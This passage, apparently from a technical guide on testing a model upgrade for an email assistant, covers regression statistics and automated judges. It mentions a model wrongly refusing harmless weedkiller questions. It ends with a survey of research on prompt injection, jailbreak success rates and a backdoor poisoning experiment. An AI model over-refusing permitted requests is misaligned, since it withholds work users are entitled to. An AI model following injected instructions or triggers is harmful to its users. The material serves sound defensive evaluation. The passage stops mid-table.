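Load can make this much worse. OpenAI said that traffic after the GPT-5.6 launch reached about twice its previous peak, according to IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report. In another post, Vaughan (2026) describes a user's report from that month that one request in ten took more than 154 seconds. This is one person's experience, but a developer who had timed the model under light load would not have expected such delays.

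The load test should send emails at the busiest rate the developer expects, perhaps Monday morning after a storm, and count timeouts, rate-limit errors and duplicate replies. A request can time out after the assistant has already sent the reply, and an automatic retry would then send it again. It is sensible to repeat the timing on several days and distrust results from a model's launch week. Mowshowitz notes that for its first few days, Sol ran one reasoning level higher than users had chosen.

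### Setting the pass marks before the test

A profile doesn't show how well the new model needs to perform. A developer who decides this after seeing the results may be tempted to accept whatever the model scored. Chishti and colleagues suggest writing the requirements beforehand as "production contracts", which are rules that set measurable limits on the model's behavior. The developer groups the test cases by what could go wrong, runs each case several times, and compares each group's results with that group's limit. A "compatibility gate" blocks the new model if any group falls short, even if the overall score is good.

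Their example is an assistant that writes database code. It must pass more than 95% of its tests for complex code, produce correctly formatted JSON every time, and have no security violations. For the email assistant, the groups might be calendar lookups, reply format, promises about prices, refusals and operating costs.

The researchers tried the idea on seven versions of Claude, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, three to five times each. The authentication and database code stayed stable from version to version, and most of the trouble was with format:

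- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python.
- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data.
- Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised.
- Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet added explanations to answers that should have contained only code.

Any of these could break an application whose overall quality score had gone up. But the study is too small to show how common such failures are, and the web interface doesn't show exact model versions or let the user hold the settings constant. The researchers also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one test the next day, and suggest that Anthropic had changed something without users seeing it. The difference could just as easily have been chance, since identical prompts sometimes passed on one run and failed on another in their tests.

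They admit that they chose their limits by intuition, but some arithmetic helps. If a model makes no errors in n independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Sixty perfect runs are consistent with an error rate of 5%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Five runs of one prompt show very little. Testing cannot establish that the assistant will never agree to a price, so the developer should also have the code hold back any reply that mentions one.

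### Drawing cases from real failures

GitHub, which hosts software projects, used similar limits in a system that scans code for leaked passwords and keys. Many of the system's alerts were false alarms, and the company wanted a language model to filter them out. Hiding a real leak is worse than showing a false alarm, so GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes three levels of criteria. The goal was to reduce false alarms. Recall, the share of real leaks caught, had to stay above a fixed limit, and a version that fell below it would not advance even if it greatly reduced false alarms. Speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable.

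On its test data, GitHub cut false alarms by 95% while keeping recall within the limit. It doesn't publish the limit or the number of cases, and it notes that the result doesn't show how the system would behave in every real situation, so the method is more useful to other developers than the 95% figure.

GitHub's team reran the tests after every significant change to the prompt, the model, the input or the surrounding code, and recorded the version of each. They changed one major thing at a time so they could tell what caused any difference. They also kept the clutter of real code in the test cases. A model asked about one suspicious value would sometimes give a plausible explanation of a different value nearby, and a test with only one candidate value would miss this error. The email tests should likewise keep the signatures, legal footers and quoted replies that real emails contain.

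When a case failed, the team traced the failure to the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding code, the dataset or the label (the recorded right answer). Labels from real use are less reliable than they look. A developer might close an alert because it was false, or because they had already replaced the leaked key. Similarly, Dana might rewrite a draft because it was wrong or because she had changed her mind, and she might send a bad one unchanged because she was in a hurry. So someone has to read the important cases before they become tests.

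GitHub reduces this reading by having a second language model, the judge, sort the cases. Clear, low-risk cases go through automatically. People review cases where the judge's confidence is low, its verdict differs from the label, or a mistake would be serious. They also check a sample of the confident verdicts, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

Rare problems may not turn up in real data for months, so GitHub fills the gaps with artificial cases modelled on failures it has seen. If one customer's email confused the assistant by mentioning two addresses, the developer can write five more emails that mention two addresses in different ways.

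The test suite should grow as the model improves and keep its old cases, including those that have become easy. A test email that the production model handles correctly every time is of little use for comparing it with another strong model, but a failure on that email can still reveal a bad prompt edit or an unannounced change by the provider. These easy cases serve as regression tests, and the developer can grade most of them with code.

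Each ability that becomes usable needs new test cases. The small model couldn't rearrange a week of visits, so testing the details would have been a waste of time. Once the production model can do it, the developer has to test what happens when two customers want the same slot, one doesn't reply, or Dana cancels the request halfway through. The assistant may well do worse on these new cases, so the developer should report them separately. Otherwise the overall pass rate could fall as the suite grows, even though the assistant has improved.

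## Comparing the two models case by case

A production model can have a higher pass rate than the small local model and still fail emails that the small model handled correctly. Suppose the email test suite has grown to 400 cases, and the developer runs both models on all of them:

| | Production model passes | Production model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model passes | 296 | 24 | 320 |
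| Small model fails | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 84%. The new model passes 40 cases the old one failed and fails 24 the old one passed, which are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is 24 of the 320 cases the old model passed, or 7.5%. Some papers divide by all 400 cases instead, which would give 6%, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

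The average weights every email equally, but the flips may matter far more than the gains. If the assistant now agrees to a price in three of the 24, Dana would be better off with the old model. She also knows what the old assistant was bad at and has no reason to check the things it always got right.

An average can stay almost the same while many answers change. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and then testing it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

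### Testing the difference in averages

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a gain like 80% to 84% could be luck. It ignores the 336 cases on which the models agree and looks only at the other 64. If the models were equally good on average, each of those 64 would be as likely to be a gain as a flip, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (gains − flips) ÷ √(gains + flips) = (40 − 24) ÷ √64 = 2

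which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. In other words, 64 fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. This calculation uses an approximation. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives about 0.060. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the same results are significant by one version and not by the other.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. A test with a cut-off of 0.05 should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of such comparisons. The exact version's rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so it is too cautious and misses real differences. The uncorrected version's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.37%. The paper recommends either the uncorrected version or a compromise called mid-p,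 which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends mid-p for small pass-or-fail tests of AI systems. For the 400 emails, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.046.

The developer should pick one version of the test before the run, so that the results don't influence the choice. But p-values of 0.046 and 0.060 are nearly the same evidence, and a confidence interval is more informative than either. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, so the production model is probably better on average, but the test can't show precisely by how much.

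The two totals aren't enough to calculate any of this. When the developer re-tuned the prompt, passes on the 80 unused emails rose from 68 to 73. If the new prompt gained five emails and lost none, the mid-p value is 0.03. If it gained eight and lost three, the value is 0.15. The developer therefore has to keep the result of every case.

The test also assumes the cases are independent. If the developer wrote five similar emails that each mention two addresses, those cases will probably flip together, so counting them as five separate results overstates the evidence. Even a very small p-value concerns only the average and doesn't make the 24 flips acceptable.

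### Why one run per case misleads

Some of the 24 flips may be due to chance. Suppose a case has a true pass rate of 0.7 under both models. The chance that it passes on the old model and fails on the new one is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of an apparent gain is the same. If 100 of the 400 emails were like this, chance alone would produce about 21 flips and 21 gains.

A single run can also hide a real change. If a case's true pass rate falls from 0.9 on the old model to 0.6 on the new one, then with one run on each, the old model passes and the new one fails only 36% of the time. The two results match 58% of the time, and the new model appears to be better the remaining 6%.

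Running the small model twice and counting the cases that flip between runs is a quick way to see how much of this is noise. To find out which cases really got worse, the developer has to run each one several times on both models and compare the pass rates. A drop too large to be explained by chance is a reliable regression. Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of pass and fail counts, shows how many runs this takes. The table assumes that the old model passed every run of a case.

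| Runs on each model | Highest score on the new model that gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 3 | None (even 0 out of 3 gives 0.10) |
| 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| 20 | 15 out of 20 |
| 50 | 44 out of 50 |

These figures are for a single case. With 400 cases, a cut-off of 0.05 could produce up to 20 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no bigger than

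0.05 × (its position in the list ÷ the number of cases)

That case and all those before it count as changed. On average, no more than about 5% of the cases flagged this way are false alarms. If 20 of the 400 emails have changed, the one with the weakest evidence needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. With 10 runs per model, a case would have to fall from 10 passes to 2 to reach that, while with 50 runs, a fall from 50 to 40 is enough.

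### Three GPT upgrades, with 50 runs per question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, the most thorough study of this kind, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives three possible upgrades, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol. They changed only the model's name in each request and ran 900 questions 50 times on each model, for 135,000 answers in all.

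They began by screening the benchmarks, because a question that every model always gets right or always gets wrong can't show a change. They drew 30 questions from each of eleven candidates and ran them ten times on all three models. A question counted as useful if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a popular knowledge test, only 2 of the 30 questions were useful. They kept the best candidate in each of three categories: SuperGPQA for graduate-level knowledge (500 questions), the hard part of Omni-MATH for olympiad mathematics (100), and IFBench for following instructions (300).

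A question counted as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's test after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The 20-point threshold excludes trivial changes, which become statistically significant with enough runs.

Xu and Wu then checked the whole method for false alarms. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the classification as if the groups were two models. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, the method found no changed questions, so noise can't explain the results below.

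| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
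| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both improvements and regressions. The average rose in six, so a developer who looked only at the average would have accepted all six, even though results were reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

The researchers also picked one run per model at random, to see what a developer with a single run would have found. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable regressions. The single runs showed 87 of them as negative flips, 105 as no change and 10 as improvements. They also showed another 88 negative flips on questions that had not reliably regressed. So about half of the apparent flips were real, and the single runs missed more than half of the reliable regressions. If the email tests behaved the same way, about 12 of the 24 flips would be real, and about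 16 other emails would have got worse that rerunning only the 24 flips would not find.

The percentages are probably too high for an ordinary test suite, because the study used benchmarks screened for room for change. A suite full of easy emails would show fewer regressions. The study also covers only one company's models and only short questions, with no tools or long tasks.

### Strict and loose scoring

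Part of the drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol on IFBench came from formatting. The benchmark scores each answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring removes some surface formatting before running the same checks. Sol averaged 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below under loose scoring. Sol followed the instructions about as well, but more of its answers failed strict scoring because of their formatting.

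Whether that counts as a regression depends on the application. If the email assistant's parser rejects any reply with a stray mark around the JSON, the customer gets no answer, even if the content is right. The developer should therefore score every test both strictly, with the current parser, and loosely, with a more forgiving one. If a case fails only under strict scoring, a few lines of code can probably fix it. If it fails under both, the new model is doing the task worse.

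### The same pattern in small models

An earlier study, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), found similar changes in models of the size developers run on laptops. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both 8 billion parameters), and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion). Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
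| Change in average (points) | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

More than half of the questions couldn't show a change, because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Among the rest, 62% changed reliably for Llama and 86% for Qwen.

Cacioli's standard for "reliable" is looser than Xu and Wu's. It divides the change in a score by the typical measurement error, a method therapists use in clinical psychology to judge whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli used one error figure for all the questions in a pair, so a change of two passes in ten was enough. But a question with a true pass rate of 0.7 under both models would show a difference of two or more passes about 46% of the time. The number of Qwen questions that deteriorated was also within the range that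 Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but chance can't explain the largest changes, since the typical changed Qwen question moved by nine passes in ten.

The Llama results also show that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem of single runs. Repeated runs at that setting usually agree, but they don't show whether the model is slightly or much more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one. One run at temperature 0 missed 179 of the 425 changes that repeated sampling found (42%). Of the 329 changes it did flag, 83 (25%) weren't reliable. That 25% is a share of the flagged items, not of the unchanged items as the paper's abstract says.

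Scores tended to fall on questions that the old version nearly always got right and rise on those it nearly always got wrong. Part of this is unavoidable, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall. The developer's original sixty emails are an extreme example, since the small model passes all of them and any change will be a loss. It is fairer to report them separately from the emails that nobody tuned for.

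Llama got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen got worse at law and better at physics, economics and psychology. The questions that changed for Llama were almost no help in predicting which would change for Qwen (a correlation of 0.11). A list of regressions from one model swap is therefore a poor guide to the regressions in another.

### Trying to predict the flips

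A signal that predicted which cases will flip would save a lot of work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal across five upgrades of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The negative flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%, depending on the models and the benchmark.

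On multiple-choice questions, the flips were largely cases the old model had only just got right. This was less true of mathematics and hardly true at all of code. The new model's own confidence was the best signal of a flip for multiple choice and easy mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, measuring how differently the two models rated the same text helped more often, but the best signal varied from one upgrade to the next.

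Confidence also worked much less well without an answer key. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu measured how often a signal ranked a random flip above a random non-flip, where guessing would score 50%. The new model's confidence scored 82–85% on questions the old model was known to have answered correctly, but 59–63% on all questions, which is the situation after release.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's gains. Of the three examples they report, one gained 1.8 points of accuracy, one broke even and one lost 0.3 points. Most of these signals require access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer with a closed production model can't use them. Running the cases is still the only dependable way to find the flips.

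All of these studies compare one version of a model with the next, and none compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a frontier model. The closest comparison is Sheng and Lu's test of Llama 2 against Llama 3, where the average gain was 29 points. They treat it as a special case because Llama 2 got so few questions right. Llama 2's confidence no longer consistently predicted the flips, and on MMLU-Pro the relationship was reversed. Flips can also be common when the gain is large. Gemma 2 scored 32 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on a mathematics benchmark but failed 17.7% of the problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved.

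For the email assistant, a frontier model will probably fail few cases because it lacks ability. More of the flips will probably come from differences in how it formats output, when it refuses and how literally it reads instructions, because the developer fitted the prompt and parser to the small model. This is a guess, and the developer's own results are better evidence than any of these percentages.

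The small model may at least help show which cases need more runs. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested models on questions about images and counted how often slight changes to an image changed a model's answer. The odds that a question was unstable for Claude Opus 4.8 were about five times as high if it was also unstable for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the 41 questions that were unstable for GPT-5.5, 31 were also unstable for Qwen. The paper measured changes in each model's own answers rather than flips between two models, but an email that the small model passes only some of the time is still a sensible candidate for extra runs on the production model.

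### Checking an automated judge

Code can check whether the assistant looked up the right day, but not whether a reply is polite or answers the question. Running 400 cases ten times on each model produces 8,000 replies, too many for a person to read, so a judge model usually grades them. Its mistakes can produce false flips or hide a real difference between the models.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes during a real swap at the software company Verint. A question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Three people together graded 146 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and the team compared five automatic measures with those grades. On the company's own test questions, the best judge passed 90.5% of the correct answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones.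 Another measure passed 75% of the wrong ones. The team dropped one set of questions because it contained too few wrong answers to show how often the judges would pass one.

If s is the share of good replies that the judge passes and f is the share of bad replies it passes, the true pass rate is

true pass rate = (judged pass rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Both rates come from a sample that people have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the same two rates and criticizes the common practice of reporting a judge's pass rate without a confidence interval. With the rates of Verint's best judge, a local model with a true pass rate of 80% would measure 79.9%, and a production model with a true pass rate of 84% would measure 82.0%, so the measured difference would be about half the true one.

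The judge's errors distort comparisons of single cases more. Suppose both models answer an email well, and the judge's errors on the two replies are independent. The chance that it passes the old reply and fails the new one is 0.905 × 0.095, or 8.6%. That gives about 25 false flips over the 296 emails that both models get right, more than the 24 true ones. Code should therefore do as much of the grading as possible, and a person should read every flip that depends on the judge's opinion.

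The formula assumes that the judge treats both models alike. Judges tend to give higher scores to long replies, confident replies and replies from their own model family, and a frontier model may well write longer emails than the small one did. Arawjo gives an example with artificial data. A developer changes a prompt to make an assistant write more plainly, but the judge favors long answers, and the plainer replies are shorter. The judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which looks like no difference. After correction with 15 human grades for each version, the new version is 1.43 points better. The bias is easy to miss because the judge's scores agree closely with a person's on a sample of replies.

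The method behind that correction is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it is

corrected average = judge's average on all replies + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the replies a person graded

The developer does this separately for each model. Suppose the judge passes 84% of the production model's replies. In a random sample of 40 of those replies, it passes 34, while a person would pass 32. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 5 percentage points too high, so the corrected figure is 79%.

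Arawjo's advice on setting this up is quite specific:

1. Write and adjust the judge's instructions on one set of replies, and check it on another. Even a small change to the instructions after seeing the check invalidates it.
2. Choose the replies for human grading at random, and grade the same cases for both models.
3. Grade at least 30 replies per model, without knowing which model wrote which.
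4. Calculate the agreement between judge and person. Cohen's kappa should be at least 0.61, and a judge below 0.41 isn't worth using.
5. Apply the correction however good the agreement looks. In one set of simulations with pass-or-fail grades, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time.

A good judge makes the human grades go further but doesn't replace them. With n human grades out of N replies, and a squared correlation of ρ² between the judge and the person, the effective number of human grades is

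n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 50 grades, 400 replies and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to about 77.

The human grades can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a judge is checked against careless grades, the resulting error rates measure its agreement with the grader, not its accuracy. Verint's assessors had to agree on rules for borderline answers as they went along. For the email assistant, Dana and the developer could each grade the same twenty replies and settle their disagreements before grading the rest.

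The check is no longer valid once the judge's own model changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with people's. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56–60% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 36–39%. The paper also reports a figure of 28% for grades that GPT-4o Mini got right and GPT-5 Mini got wrong. This must be a share of all the grades, not of GPT-4o Mini's correct ones as the paper says, because 28% of the correct ones would be too few to explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

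The same change of model slightly improved accuracy when a more detailed prompt broke each query into a list of questions. Minor updates caused fewer new errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the simple prompt. Even so, newer versions were not consistently better judges. The developer shouldn't upgrade the judge and the email model at the same time.

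### Deciding the rules before the run

Like the pass marks for the capability profile, the rules for this comparison should be in writing before the run. They cover the following:

- **The cases.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking whether the new output breaks a rule, not whether the wording is the same. The choice of abilities comes from the capability profile, and the set should include the existing regression tests.
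- **The number of runs.** This depends on the smallest loss worth finding and on the test budget. Xu and Wu mention a comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by the company Toloka, which ran 711 business tasks five times each. A practical compromise is to run every case about ten times, then run the ones that seem worse 50 more times. The final verdict should use only the new runs, because the developer picked those cases for their bad luck as well as their bad results.
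- **The loss that would matter.** Xu and Wu used 20 percentage points per question. The developer also needs a limit on how many ordinary cases may regress.
- **The critical cases.** These must not regress at all, whatever happens to the average. Agreeing to a price, deleting an appointment and sending one customer's address to another would all belong here.
- **The scoring.** This means the strict and loose parsers, the version of McNemar's test, and the judge's model and instructions.

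A case-by-case comparison also needs the old model's results. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five moves away from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding to requests. By then a comparison is impossible unless someone saved the old outputs. A small local model avoids this problem as long as the developer keeps its file and settings, but the problem will arise the next time the developer replaces the production model.

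Suppose the developer marks 30 of the 400 emails as critical and allows up to eight ordinary regressions. After ten runs per model, 46 emails look worse. After 50 more runs on each of those, 19 have reliably regressed:

| What went wrong | Cases | Passes under loose scoring? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra marks around the JSON | 8 | Yes | Make the parser more forgiving |
| Offers a day the customer had already ruled out | 5 | No | Edit the prompt |
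| Refuses harmless questions about weedkiller | 4 | No | Edit the prompt |
| Agrees to a price (critical) | 2 | No | Have the code hold back such replies |

The swap fails on both counts, even though the average rose by four points. The parser change alone would cut the ordinary regressions from 17 to nine, still one too many. The two price cases would block the release even if everything else passed. After making all four changes, the developer runs the 400 cases again.

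## Why the same security weaknesses appear in models of every size

On two of the 400 test emails, the production model agreed to a price by mistake. A sender could try to cause this deliberately by putting instructions for the assistant in an email, which is called prompt injection. Larger models are still vulnerable to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals.

Good evidence supports the claim that models of every size have the same kinds of security weakness. This doesn't show that size is irrelevant to security, because attacks may still succeed more often at some sizes than at others. The claim that they succeed equally often at every size has much weaker support, and some studies contradict it.

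The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Even strong models have a rate above zero. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injection on 19 models working as agents, and the attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of the attacked runs. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried two kinds of automated jailbreak on three Claude models. The jailbreaks worked in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Those rates are low, but an attacker can keep trying. At 2.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

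### Instructions and data in one stream

The email assistant's prompt puts the developer's instructions and an email from a stranger into a single sequence of tokens. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, because it has no separate channel for data.

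The chat template marks where each piece of text came from, but the marks are tokens too. The model is trained to give them weight, but the software doesn't force it to. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The weakness is the same in an 8-billion-parameter model and a frontier model because both read text in the same way, but that doesn't determine how often an attack will work.

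Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, tested this with the official notices that warn pilots of closed runways and other hazards. Crude planted text had no effect on three of four commercial models. Brooker then wrote planted text in the abbreviated style of a real notice and tried it on seven models, five of them commercial. All seven reported some of it as fact, in 6% to 40% of attacked cases. None made such claims when given 60 notices without planted text. Adding a prompt rule that a notice's free text can't override its coded fields stopped a later set of attacks on all five commercial models, but only partly protected the two open-weight ones.

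### Training to follow instructions

Makers train models to follow instructions, and an attacker's instructions look much like a developer's. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite 804 instructions more concisely. It did so correctly for only 19.8% of them. The task was easy, but the model had to edit each instruction instead of carrying it out.

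If models are vulnerable because they follow instructions, better models could be easier to attack. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that this may be true because better models use tools more reliably and can carry out longer series of steps, but it tested only a 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence. Of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, the last was the best at following instructions and had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. But size can't explain the difference between the two 70B models.

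*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results and found that larger models were also easier to manipulate in most settings. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size for Gemma 3 but irregularly for Qwen 3, where attacks on the smallest model succeeded 99.9% of the time in one setting. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 (26.3%) than on the smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%), but GPT-5.4 was in between at 12.6%. Brooker found no ordering by size among seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, whose failure rates were all between 52.9% and 63.9%. That comparison had no matched clean notices, so some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

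Training can also make a model much harder to attack. Chen and colleagues put untrusted text in a separate, marked part of the prompt, then trained the model to prefer answers to the real task over answers to an injected one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on one benchmark and from 53.8% to 0.5% on another. The share of correct rewrites rose to 78.9%. Attack success rates fell for all three Llama models, so whether a model had this training mattered more than its size. The researchers call their method an initial step and don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

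### Refusals that fail on unfamiliar requests

A model learns when to refuse from examples of harmful requests. If a harmful request looks very different from those examples, the model may be able to answer it but not detect that it is harmful.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave 250 prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave at least partly harmful answers to 7.7% of direct harmful requests and 62.3% of those disguised by encoding or unusual spelling. The disguises worked 56% to 72% of the time on every model, including four that gave no harmful answers to direct requests. These figures probably overstate the danger, because another language model judged the answers and rated only 7.1% of those to disguised requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a person found much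 less harm.

### Shared data, shared attacks and poisoning

One reason attacks carry over between models may be that model makers train on much of the same public web text and use similar methods to teach instruction-following and refusal. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 14B and tried them unchanged on other models. The jailbreaks worked on average 41.2% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study can't show whether shared training is the cause, and the lower rates on hosted models may come from extra filters.

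Attackers can also use public web text to tamper with models, because anyone can publish a page that ends up in a training set. Planting text there to teach a model bad behaviour is called poisoning. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that point. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Here, the phrase was meant to make the model write gibberish.

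Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some with different amounts of clean data. One hundred documents never reliably created the backdoor, while 250 were enough at every size.

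Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The models in the main runs were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked on both.

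The effect wasn't identical at every size. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and treated a rise above 50 as clear damage. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 documents, the results for different sizes were hard to tell apart.

This is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect against poisoning, but only for a simple, low-stakes backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting around refusals, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. The models had also not been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which a real backdoor would have to survive. For the email assistant, the main lesson is that ordinary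 test emails won't reveal a backdoor unless one happens to contain the trigger, and that a clean result on the small model is no evidence about the production model's training data.

### How often jailbreaks succeed at each size

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that size helps. Pal tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests each, first sent plainly and then wrapped in published jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models. Its last column compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

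| Model | Plain request | Wrapped request | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 times |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 times |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 5.7 times |

Wrapping the request made a large difference for every model, which supports the first claim. But the smallest Qwen model failed more than five times as often as the largest. Phi and Mixtral don't fit the trend of larger models failing less often. Phi did better than the Qwen model with nearly twice its parameters, and Mixtral did much worse than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

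Parameter count may not explain the whole drop. Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters locally with 4-bit quantization, which can change refusals, and used hosted versions of the larger models with different sampling settings. Pal notes that running one model both ways would be the decisive check, but didn't do it. The study is therefore weak evidence about size, but its comparison is fairly realistic for developers because swapping models changes the same things at once.

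Among small models, size seems to matter much less. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks*, tried 12 attacks on 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, which is negligible. For two attacks that the model has to understand, it was +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models did worse. The researchers also tested two larger models for comparison, and one of them shows both effects:

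| Attack | StableLM 2 1.6B | StableLM 2 12B |
|---|---|---|
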